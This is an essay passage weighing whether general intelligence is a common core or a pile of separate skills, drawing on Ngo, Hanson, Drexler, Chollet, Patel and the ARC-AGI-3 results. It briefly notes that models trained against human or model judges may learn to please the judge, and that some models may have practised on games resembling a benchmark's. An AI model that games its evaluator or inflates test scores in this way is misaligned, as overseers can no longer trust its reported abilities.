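Christiano's argument is also about the successive machines an industry builds, whereas Ngo's is about what happens inside one learner as it learns more. The models on sale could improve steadily from year to year even if each one's understanding leapt suddenly during training. Evidence of steady progress across the industry therefore supports Christiano's argument more directly than Ngo's.

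### Ngo's forecast after five years

Ngo began his 2021 case by observing that AI keeps meeting grand challenges with far less general systems than people had expected. The program that mastered chess was useless for anything else, and those that mastered Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding were not much broader. He expected this to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

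The part about mathematics looks right. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the leading contest for school pupils, and mathematicians now use AI on research problems too. Programming is harder to judge, because AI can write most of the code for a project without being better than the best programmers. AI is further behind in research, where agents can do much of the engineering in a study, but people still usually decide which questions are worth asking and whether the results are sound.

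Ngo was less accurate about how narrow the successful systems would be. A leading model of 2026 can do advanced mathematics, write programs and navigate unfamiliar games, whereas each system he listed could do only one thing. His continuum predicts this breadth better than his forecast does, because a model that absorbs patterns from every field should improve in many of them together.

Whether these models are still "a long way from AGI" depends heavily on the definition. Ngo told Filan that he meant AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence humans have, and he admitted that this was imprecise. Someone who looks only at the range of tasks could say that AGI has arrived alongside superhuman mathematics, and that Ngo's forecast was wrong. Under a stricter definition, which requires AGI to do every desk job as well as a skilled professional,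 one would say that it has not arrived and that the forecast is doing well.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Ngo thought AIs might soon pass many versions of it while still a long way from AGI. Yudkowsky replied that this could be true only of restricted versions. He compared the machine to a person trying to pass as an AGI in front of an AGI, who would need all of an AGI's powers as well as their own. Ngo suggested specifying the judge's ability, the ability of the people the machine imitates, and how many hours the judge spends preparing. Neither of them specified "a long way from AGI" in that much detail.

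## The view that many separate skills are enough

Machines could perhaps do nearly all the work people do without any one machine being general. A city gets its bread, plumbing and surgery from different people, and a large enough collection of specialised AI systems might divide up the work in the same way. Robin Hanson defended an early version of this view against Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, the two debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI collected the posts in a book in 2013. "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability.

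### Knowledge or architecture

In December 2008 Hanson wrote in praise of Cyc, a project to build an AI from a vast database of logically connected facts that people enter by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written a program called EURISKO, and by Hanson's account the lesson he took from it was that "architecture is overrated". In this view, machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so programmers should enter knowledge until the machine has enough to ask good questions and read for itself. Hanson found this plausible. Similarly, a chemist learns more from a chemistry journal than a beginner does because the chemist already knows more chemistry, not because the chemist has a better-designed brain.

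If ability is mostly a large stock of knowledge and tools, no single discovery should improve all of it at once. This is a reason to doubt the kind of sudden takeoff that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*. In his scenario, a small team with tiny resources applies one big innovation in software architecture to its AI and then advances very quickly (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

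Yudkowsky replied to the post on Cyc that knowing how to generate facts from general principles is much better than being told a lot of facts. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree. But Cyc has not done well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, includes Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge. Language models now answer questions on most subjects after learning from ordinary text, without anyone having to enter the facts as logic.

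When GPT-3 wrote a working app from a short description, Yudkowsky called it "a substantial victory" for his model over Hanson's, because nobody had trained GPT-3 on that problem specifically. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Hanson's model implied that deep learning could not work at all, since each skill would need its own custom engineering.

However, the review's author warns that people's memories of the debate differ somewhat from what the two men argued. GPT-3 counts against entering facts by hand and against training a separate system for every field. It counts much less against the idea that ability comes mostly from what a system has absorbed, because GPT-3 has a fairly simple design and was trained on an enormous amount of text.

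Hanson did not address the claim about GPT-3 by name, but he responded to the new systems in general in *Foom Update* (Hanson, 2022). He granted that they performed impressively "on an impressively wide range of tasks" and that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though perhaps no more than in most earlier AI. He thus conceded something about how broad a single system can be. He still saw little support for a sudden takeoff, in which AI quickly surpasses people, because the new systems had done almost nothing to improve themselves and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best.

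### Services that build other services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, presents a version of the view that doesn't depend on hand-written knowledge. He starts from the AI services companies were already selling, such as translation, speech recognition, image recognition and search. A service is a system that does a particular kind of task on request. Drexler argues that developers can keep adding services until they cover the whole range of tasks, and he calls the result comprehensive AI services.

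New tasks keep appearing, so a fixed set of services would soon have gaps. Drexler answers that developing a service is itself a set of tasks that AI can take over one by one. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service could interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, a second could suggest a design, a third could build and test it, and a fourth could monitor the finished scheduler and collect complaints. The scheduler itself would not be able to develop AI. If other services speed up research on AI itself, the whole collection could improve very quickly without any single system rewriting its own code.

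This plan relies on separating learning from competence. A person who learns to drive has both that skill and the ability to learn others. A developer can instead combine millions of miles of experience a day from many cars, train a driving system centrally, and install copies that do not learn. Drexler sees little reason to think that a system that designs aircraft should also have the capabilities of an AI developer.

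Drexler's services could still have broad knowledge. He suggests that a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering, and that training it for both quality and efficiency would make it use its computation only for translating. His view is therefore less opposed to a common core than it first appears, because a system that understands engineering well enough to translate a bridge designer's manual has already learned much of what a bridge designer knows. Yudkowsky could reply that such a system would need only a few alterations to design bridges. Drexler could accept that and still say that nobody has to make them.

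Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and he attributes it to the whole collection of services. This leaves open whether the development services themselves need a common core. He admits that fundamental innovations, and the choice of what range of designs an automated search should explore, will depend on human insight "for some time to come", so on his account people supply some of the generality.

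Drexler has support from Ngo's observation, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, that machines met several grand challenges with much less generality than people had expected. But Ngo's doubts about the task-based approach apply here too. A service that develops other services still needs something to train them on, and the chief executive in Ngo's example makes too few decisions, each too unlike the last, to provide it. Drexler could divide the job into forecasting, legal analysis, drafting and so on, but someone would still have to combine the results into a decision, and he expects people to keep that part. In his view, there is little pressure to hand strategic decisions over, because they have higher stakes and less need for speed than tactical ones, and people can evaluate the advice they get. That may well be how companies want to work, so a collection of services might not have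 to do the chief executive's job, but this doesn't show that it could.

### A practice environment for every skill

AI companies now pursue a version of this idea inside a single model. They look for a valuable skill that their models lack, build an environment where a model can practice it, and include that environment in the next large training run. They then repeat the process for the next missing skill.

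Suppose the skill is handling refunds for an online shop. The developers build a working imitation of the shop's software and fill it with invented customers, orders and complaints. They may also pay experienced staff to record themselves handling refunds, so that the model can start by imitating them. The model then attempts thousands of cases. After each attempt, a program checks the shop's records and gives a reward if the right customer received the right amount and nothing else changed. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. This approach partly resembles Cyc, but experts supply recorded work and scored exercises instead of logical statements.

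On this view, training a model on many separate skills could automate most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so, even if the model learns less efficiently than a person. Each human worker has to learn the job separately, whereas developers can train one model and copy it. If it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill that a million people use at work, that is $10 per worker, so the model can need vastly more practice than a person and still be cheaper to train.

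The cost may also fall, because AI already writes much of the code that such environments need. This would be a practical form of Drexler's service of developing new services. Models might also need less training for each new skill. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, has improved at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it. If this transfer grew with each added environment, a model might eventually learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do. Developers would then have built a general learner by accumulating skills, as Ngo's continuum would lead us to expect.

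Without that carry-over, the pipeline has several limits, one of which is the cost of rare skills. If only 500 people in the world use a skill, the same $10 million comes to $20,000 per person, and developers may have to pay it again when the work changes. Much expertise is like this, such as knowing how a particular factory's machines malfunction.

Scoring is another limit, because a program can check a refund but can't easily check whether a manager was right to reorganise a department. Developers can ask people or other models to judge the result, but the model may then learn to please the judge. Mistakes in the environment can also mislead the model. If the imitation software has more bugs than the original, a model may learn to assume that a button is broken when it does nothing, even though the model clicked the wrong button.

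Besides completing individual tasks, someone running a long project has to decide which tasks it needs, notice when two of them conflict and drop the ones that no longer matter. A model could score well on every task and still be bad at managing the project. Developers can try to build environments for whole projects, but each attempt then takes much longer and is harder to score.

Finally, nobody can build an environment for a field that doesn't exist yet, because someone has to know what good work in it looks like. In 1930, nobody could have written a scored course in computer programming. The pipeline avoids the problem of non-ancestral domains by training the model on each one, which makes that domain ancestral. A model trained on engineering this way may be an excellent engineer, but its skill can't show whether training in other fields would have been enough to make it one.

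The case for separate skills is therefore strongest for common jobs whose results a computer can check. Mastering those jobs alone would change the economy a great deal. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others see the need for so much special practice as a sign that the models don't learn the way humans do.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think AI developers should embrace specialisation. They compare AI systems to organisms, which often have to give up performance in one niche to gain it in another. They also cite AlphaFold, whose developers made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by designing and training it for that task alone. In their view, a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would be unlikely to match the best specialist at either.

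Goldfeder and colleagues weaken this conclusion by allowing that a combined system might match the specialists if different parts of it specialised in different tasks. Some large models already work somewhat like this, sending each input to only a few parts of the network. The researchers see this as an acknowledgement that uniform generality doesn't work. But developers still train and run such a model as one system, so it also combines breadth with specialisation.

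The paper still leaves a place for broad learning. It proposes aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The measure of success is how quickly the system learns something new. The paper favours self-supervised learning, where a system learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, along with world models that let it plan. These methods are meant to supply "generic knowledge" that helps with many tasks.

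This is much closer to Beth's map than to Alice's routes in the story of the two newcomers. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, although they object to his calling it general. They also reject lists of fixed skills as a way to measure progress, because there are too many possible skills to test them all. That objection applies equally to a company that builds one environment after another. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialised systems as the product, with a very adaptable learner behind them.

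Speed of adaptation is a good goal but awkward to measure, because a model that saw a task during pretraining will seem to learn it almost instantly. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account for this reason. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Part of their case rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For example, if three boxes, A, B and C, can each hold a coin or be empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens A, then B, then C will find the first coin in the first box in four of the arrangements, in the second box in two and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. Any other searcher who never opens a box twice will get the same totals, including one who starts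 at C and works backwards.

The theorem extends this to any search over a finite number of places. If we average over every possible way of filling the places, all methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well. One method can do better than another on some problems only by doing worse on others.

Now suppose that a box can hold a coin only if every box to its right holds one too. This leaves four arrangements: no coins, a coin in C, coins in B and C, or coins in all three. The searcher who starts at C finds a coin on the first try in three of the four, while the one who starts at A finds one in only one. When the problems have a pattern, one method can do better than another across the whole set.

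Most problems in the theorem's average have no such pattern. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer has to cover 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Listing all of a rule's answers takes 1,024 binary digits. In any given code, fewer than one rule in 16 million has a description shorter than 1,000 binary digits, because there are too few descriptions that short. If someone picks a rule at random from the full set, seeing some of its answers doesn't help predict the rest.

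Unlike problems chosen in this way, real problems share regularities. The same mechanics apply to a spear, a bridge and an aeroplane wing, and most things are much the same today as they were yesterday. A learner that uses these regularities can get better at many real fields together while doing worse only on problems that nobody will ever have. The theorem therefore allows a learner that is very good at everything people care about, even though it rules out one that is best at everything imaginable.

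Goldfeder and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that a method succeeds by making assumptions that fit its problems. This is correct, but the theorem doesn't establish how narrow those assumptions have to be. They can be as narrow as "this is a protein" or as broad as "the world follows regular laws".

They also argue from limited resources, which they present as another way of framing the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task eventually gets almost none. But this assumes that work on one task does not count towards another. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 units of training, and 60 of those units are the same for all ten. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units in total, whereas a single learner needs 60 + 10 × 40, or 460. A specialist that spent all 460 units on one task would probably still be the best at it. If the tasks share nothing,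 the single learner also needs 1,000 units, and if they interfere with each other, it could need more. The argument thus depends on how much different tasks have in common, which is the main point in dispute.

### Hassabis and LeCun on the word "general"

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's claim on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In December 2025 Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", though he accepted the practical side of the theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He argued that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable. His argument also covers today's large AI models, since he regards both the brain and these models as approximate Turing machines.

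This isn't enough to support his conclusion. Being able to carry out any computation in principle doesn't mean a system can learn to do so from a reasonable amount of experience. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but someone would still have to write the program.

Hassabis made a better point about chess when he said it was amazing that humans could have invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun had said that humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Human ability can be far from the best possible in one field, as in LeCun's example, and still extend to many others, as Hassabis's examples show.

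Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary. LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people can learn a wide range of useful things but can't learn everything well. Hassabis calls that "general", and LeCun doesn't want to. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are only arguing about semantics. They answer that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is defining its goal, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That warning is sensible, but it has no bearing on how broadly people can learn.

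The Boeing 747 also provides some support for Hanson and Drexler. No single person could design and build one, and Boeing relied on thousands of specialists who each knew a small part of the work. But almost any of those specialists could have trained for a different part, or for a different career, if they had started early enough. Drexler's individual services would not have that flexibility, so the systems that develop them would have to provide it.

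## The view that adding skills does not make a learner

Some researchers think that general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills, and that no collection of existing skills amounts to it. A Boeing engineer uses this ability when retraining to work on a different part of the aircraft, but it isn't on any list of the skills needed to build one. Suppose developers train a model on a thousand jobs, and the first takes ten million practice attempts. If the thousandth also takes ten million, the model can do far more than it could at first but is no better at learning. It would also be easy to overrate, because it would pass almost any exam on those thousand jobs.

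### What Chollet's definition counts

Chollet gave this view its most exact form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He warned that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it barely generalises. He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which depends on four quantities. Scope is the range of tasks on which we judge the system. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system met in practice.

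For a single task and a fixed level of skill, the core of his formula is generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. The full version averages this over all the tasks in the scope.

Two hypothetical programs learn a new card game and end up winning equally often against the same opponents. In made-up units, both start with priors of 2, and the opponents pose a generalisation difficulty of 10. The first program needs 3 units of experience and the second needs 48, so the first scores 10/(2 + 3), or 2, and the second scores 10/(2 + 48), or 0.2. The first is ten times as intelligent on this task, although nobody could tell by watching them play. If the first program's designers had built in a strategy guide that raised its priors to 45, its score would fall to 10/(45 + 3), or about 0.21, roughly the same as the second program's. If the opponents only played hands from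 the practice sessions, the difficulty would be close to zero, and so would both scores.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet's definition is about how quickly someone would learn a new operation. A bright ten-year-old may learn new things faster than an experienced surgeon, but patients would still choose the surgeon.

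### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used AI companies' spending as evidence that their models are poor learners. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel noted that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes this training pointless, or they will not, which means that AGI is not close. By AGI he meant something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

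His clearest example is robotics. With very little training, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. A machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Nobody has one, so developers have to collect examples from a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

He also described a dinner with a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said developers could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but said that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains many such small tasks, which change from day to day. He argued that building a training pipeline for each task would not be worthwhile, and that human workers are valuable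 because nobody has to build one for them.

Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared paying experts for worked examples to the old expert systems, in which programmers wrote down experts' reasoning as rules. Millidge concluded that the models still lack "the critical core of learning". His view is compatible with Yudkowsky's idea of a common core, and adds the claim that today's training has not produced it.

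The first half of the dilemma is too strong. If an environment costs $10 million and brings in $2 million a month, it pays for itself in five months, so a company might build it even if it expected a true learner within a year. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than teaching it again for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He may be right, but spending on rehearsal still tells us little about when companies expect models to learn for themselves.

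Rehearsing skills in training might also produce a model that can learn new ones, if each new training environment makes the next skill easier to pick up. Patel himself described this as the AI companies' bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. Optimists care more about how well a model learns within a session than about wasteful training, since many users share the cost of training. If a model could take six months of work into account at once, in its context window, it might learn a job without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

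Patel's main doubt was about which skills models can practise in bulk. Developers can have a thousand copies of a model try to complete the same unfinished program, but if they sent a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. He thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, although both are easy to check. His argument is about how many skills developers can train this way, and it leaves open whether learning those skills makes the next one easier to learn.

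By late 2026 there was some evidence that models can do tasks they were not explicitly trained on. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it also outperformed most purpose-built robot systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, describes asking the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked first time. Anthropic is describing its own product, and Mollick's task draws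 heavily on programming, which developers train models on intensively. Still, Patel's robotics example is weaker than it was in 2025.

Others told Patel that the pipeline does not have to produce a good learner directly, only an AI researcher good enough to invent one. In 2025 he found this "super implausible", because the researcher would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. But an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention provides, just as people who could not fly built the first aeroplanes. AI researchers could also work with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by about 1.9 times. At that rate, two years of work takes just under 13 months.

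Patel has since shortened his timeline considerably. In 2025 he expected AGI within a decade or two, and thought that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends his essay predicting superintelligence by 2030 through AI that helps build better AI. He still says that the models are less productive because they lack basic learning capabilities, but he no longer concludes from this that the wait will be long.

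### Two students of programming

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the importance of learning on the job, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve set problems against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

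The story shows why equal scores can mislead when practice is unequal, as Chollet also argues. It doesn't show that long practice does harm, since the first student might have been just as talented after 100 hours. Sutskever also considered whether people learn quickly only because evolution gave them a head start. He found that plausible for sight and movement, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent to have shaped human evolution. If people learn even these fields quickly and reliably, he argued, they may have a better way of learning.

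Patel later estimated, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens, or pieces of text, by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A student may try a textbook exercise once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times. Patel doubts that models have become much more efficient at learning from their training data in recent years, and credits most of their progress to more and better data.

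The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. A word count leaves out most of what a child sees and touches, and some of the model's extra text goes toward covering more subjects than any person does, since no one knows law, medicine and every popular programming language. A fairer comparison would give a person and a model the same new subject and count how many examples each needed to learn it. But the gap is so large that these corrections are unlikely to close it.

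### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means building on past knowledge as new experience arrives, without losing what was there before. Language models in ordinary use don't do this. Telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, according to Transformer. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but they would risk catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

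After Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, it could still follow instructions. Transformer is therefore too pessimistic in describing forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. But one round of training on one subject doesn't show that a model could keep its skills while learning something new most days for years, as an employee does.

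Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but companies mostly deployed better note-taking that year. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after the summer of 2026, describes large collections of text files from which software picks relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The software often picks the wrong passages, and the essay jokes about a Claude model that ends an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. The essay presents a system that updates its weights every night from the day's work only as a possible end point.

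Notes hold facts and instructions well but are worse at conveying judgement that is hard to put into words, such as the biologist's ability to recognise a macrophage. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He may be right, but this is a founder's claim about his own methods.

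### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet has also tried to measure the ability he defined. His ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles that need little specialised knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker has to work out the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. By 2025 AI was doing well on some of these puzzles, but the organisers concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how much relevant knowledge their training had covered.

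ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody explains the rules, the objects or the goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

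The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the organisers score each level by dividing a human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. The AI's internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it lasts.

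The same article gives a good example of skill without generality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using software that people had written by hand for that game, so part of the skill came from the programmers. With the same software, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | below 1% | – |
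| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features designed by the model's provider, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with these features, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Much of the difference therefore came from what the model could remember. The December figures are from Faisal (2026),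 in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the organisers' annual results.

Astra also needed little experience. In one set of runs with its provider's features, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player, but ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it says that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. Astra used a compact code of its own to record each game's objects, rules and planned moves. The organisers noticed that leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Success on a single game can therefore come suddenly even if average scores rise gradually.

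ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true of running a business or a laboratory. According to Faisal, the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

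### Practice the score cannot see

In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores rose rapidly within months. Companies added skills to their models during 2026, and the models became far better at working out games they had never seen. This counts against the strongest form of his side's case, that adding skills leaves the ability to gain new ones unchanged.

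The models may, however, have practised on similar games. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but a developer can still build thousands in the same style. Training on those would be like reading the strategy guide in the card game, because it would raise a model's priors and the score counts only actions taken during the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the rules of one conventional puzzle before taking any action, yet it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that mixed its rules in an unusual way. Witness's creator thinks these results fit training on similar games, though he cannot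 tell what data Anthropic used.

Solving unfamiliar puzzles therefore no longer separates people from the best models, at least when the puzzles are short and have fixed rules. The remaining case for the view is that models need vastly more training data than people and don't retain what they learn in use. Astra's weights, for example, don't change as it plays. A better test of whether learning lasts would put a model in one unfamiliar job for six months, then check whether it needed less help by the end and could still do everything else as well as before.

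## How minds shaped by foraging came to do engineering

Human apprentices pass something close to that six-month test all the time. They start in an unfamiliar trade, need less help over the months, and seldom lose their other skills. Many of them learn work that did not exist while the human brain was evolving, such as designing bridges. Alfred Russel Wallace, who worked out the theory of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, came to believe that natural selection could not explain this ability.

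### Wallace's problem

Natural selection preserves a change only if it helps its owner at the time, so it cannot prepare an organ for later use. Wallace (1870) argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* that the human brain breaks this rule. On a common scale of brain size, he put the great apes at 10, the peoples he called savage at 26 and those he called civilised at 32. He thought a forager's life took little more thought than an ape's, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. The human brain seemed to him "prepared in advance", and he inferred that some higher power had guided its development.

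He made the argument again in 1889, in *Darwinism Applied to Man*, with mathematics as his example. If early people had almost no mathematical ability, he argued, something must have developed it very quickly. If they had the ability but never used it, selection would not have favoured it. Either way, he could not see how mathematics had ever determined who lived and who died. He wrote that the Greeks resisted the Persians through military training and patriotism, not with the help of their few mathematicians.

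He also pointed out that traits which selection maintains, such as running speed, vary by only about a fifth either side of the average. But he guessed that fewer than one person in a hundred had any real gift for mathematics, and that the best mathematicians had a hundred or even a thousand times as much of it as ordinary people. He was confusing what people have learned with what they could learn. In a country with hardly any schools, perhaps one adult in a hundred can read. The rest would score zero on a reading test, although nearly all of them could have learned.

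Wallace was wrong about foragers, too. He inferred that people with few number words lacked the ability to do arithmetic, and he compared foragers' hunting to that of wolves and jaguars. Yet he also reported that people in many parts of the world had learned from Europeans to play the best modern music in military bands. Part of his problem remains, because people from any society can learn calculus, though nobody's foraging ancestors did any.

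Few scientists now accept his solution. Selection can produce an ability that has no use at the time as a by-product of a useful one. Fingers that evolved for gripping, for example, can also play the piano. An explanation has to identify the useful ability and show how it extends to mathematics and engineering.

### What a hunter has to know

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the useful ability was reasoning about causes, combined with language and cooperation. *The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) explains that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving better claws or livers, which takes many generations. People do it within a lifetime by inventing traps, poisons and ways of hunting together, and their prey cannot evolve fast enough to keep up. The anthropologists John Tooby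 and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche.

Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. At the entrance they burn material from old termite nests, which makes thick smoke. They look for smoke coming out of the other entrances and seal those with earth. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. After the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it until the others could hear the knot knocking underground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

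Hunting takes some biology, physics and geometry, and a lot of teamwork. Pinker calls the everyday versions of such knowledge intuitive theories, and they take years to acquire. Hunter-gatherer men eat more food than they bring home until they are about 18, and their output does not peak until 32.

Pinker proposes that people can do algebra because they can apply these intuitive theories to abstract subjects by metaphor, and then combine the results. We speak of prices going up, for example, and draw them on a graph as if they had a height. Language shows how many results combination can produce. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word, there are about 10²⁰ possible sentences of 20 words.

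Suppose an apprentice has to design a small wooden footbridge. She already knows that solid objects need support, that a long plank sags more than a short one, and that a ruler bends easily when flat but hardly at all on its edge. From this she can guess that a plank is stronger on its edge, but she needs schooling to work out how much stronger. At college she learns that the strength of a rectangular beam is proportional to its width times the square of its depth. For a plank 20 centimetres wide and 5 thick, that product is 20 × 5², or 500, when the plank is laid flat, and 5 × 20², or 2,000, when it is on its edge. The plank can therefore carry four times as much on its edge, provided that it does not tip over or buckle.

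If Pinker is right, abstract thinking should keep traces of its physical and social origins, and a new subject should be much easier to learn with a good physical analogy. Engineering should be easier than quantum mechanics, as it is for most students. But his account depends heavily on our ability to use metaphor. The ability to see that two unlike things share a structure, whatever they are, is itself very general, so someone who believes in a common core could say that Pinker has found part of it.

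### Many special systems

Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides put more weight on specialised systems, often called modules. They argue that a learner with no built-in knowledge would face too many possibilities to learn anything useful in time. They therefore expect selection to have built separate systems for recurring problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators and noticing when someone takes a benefit without paying for it.

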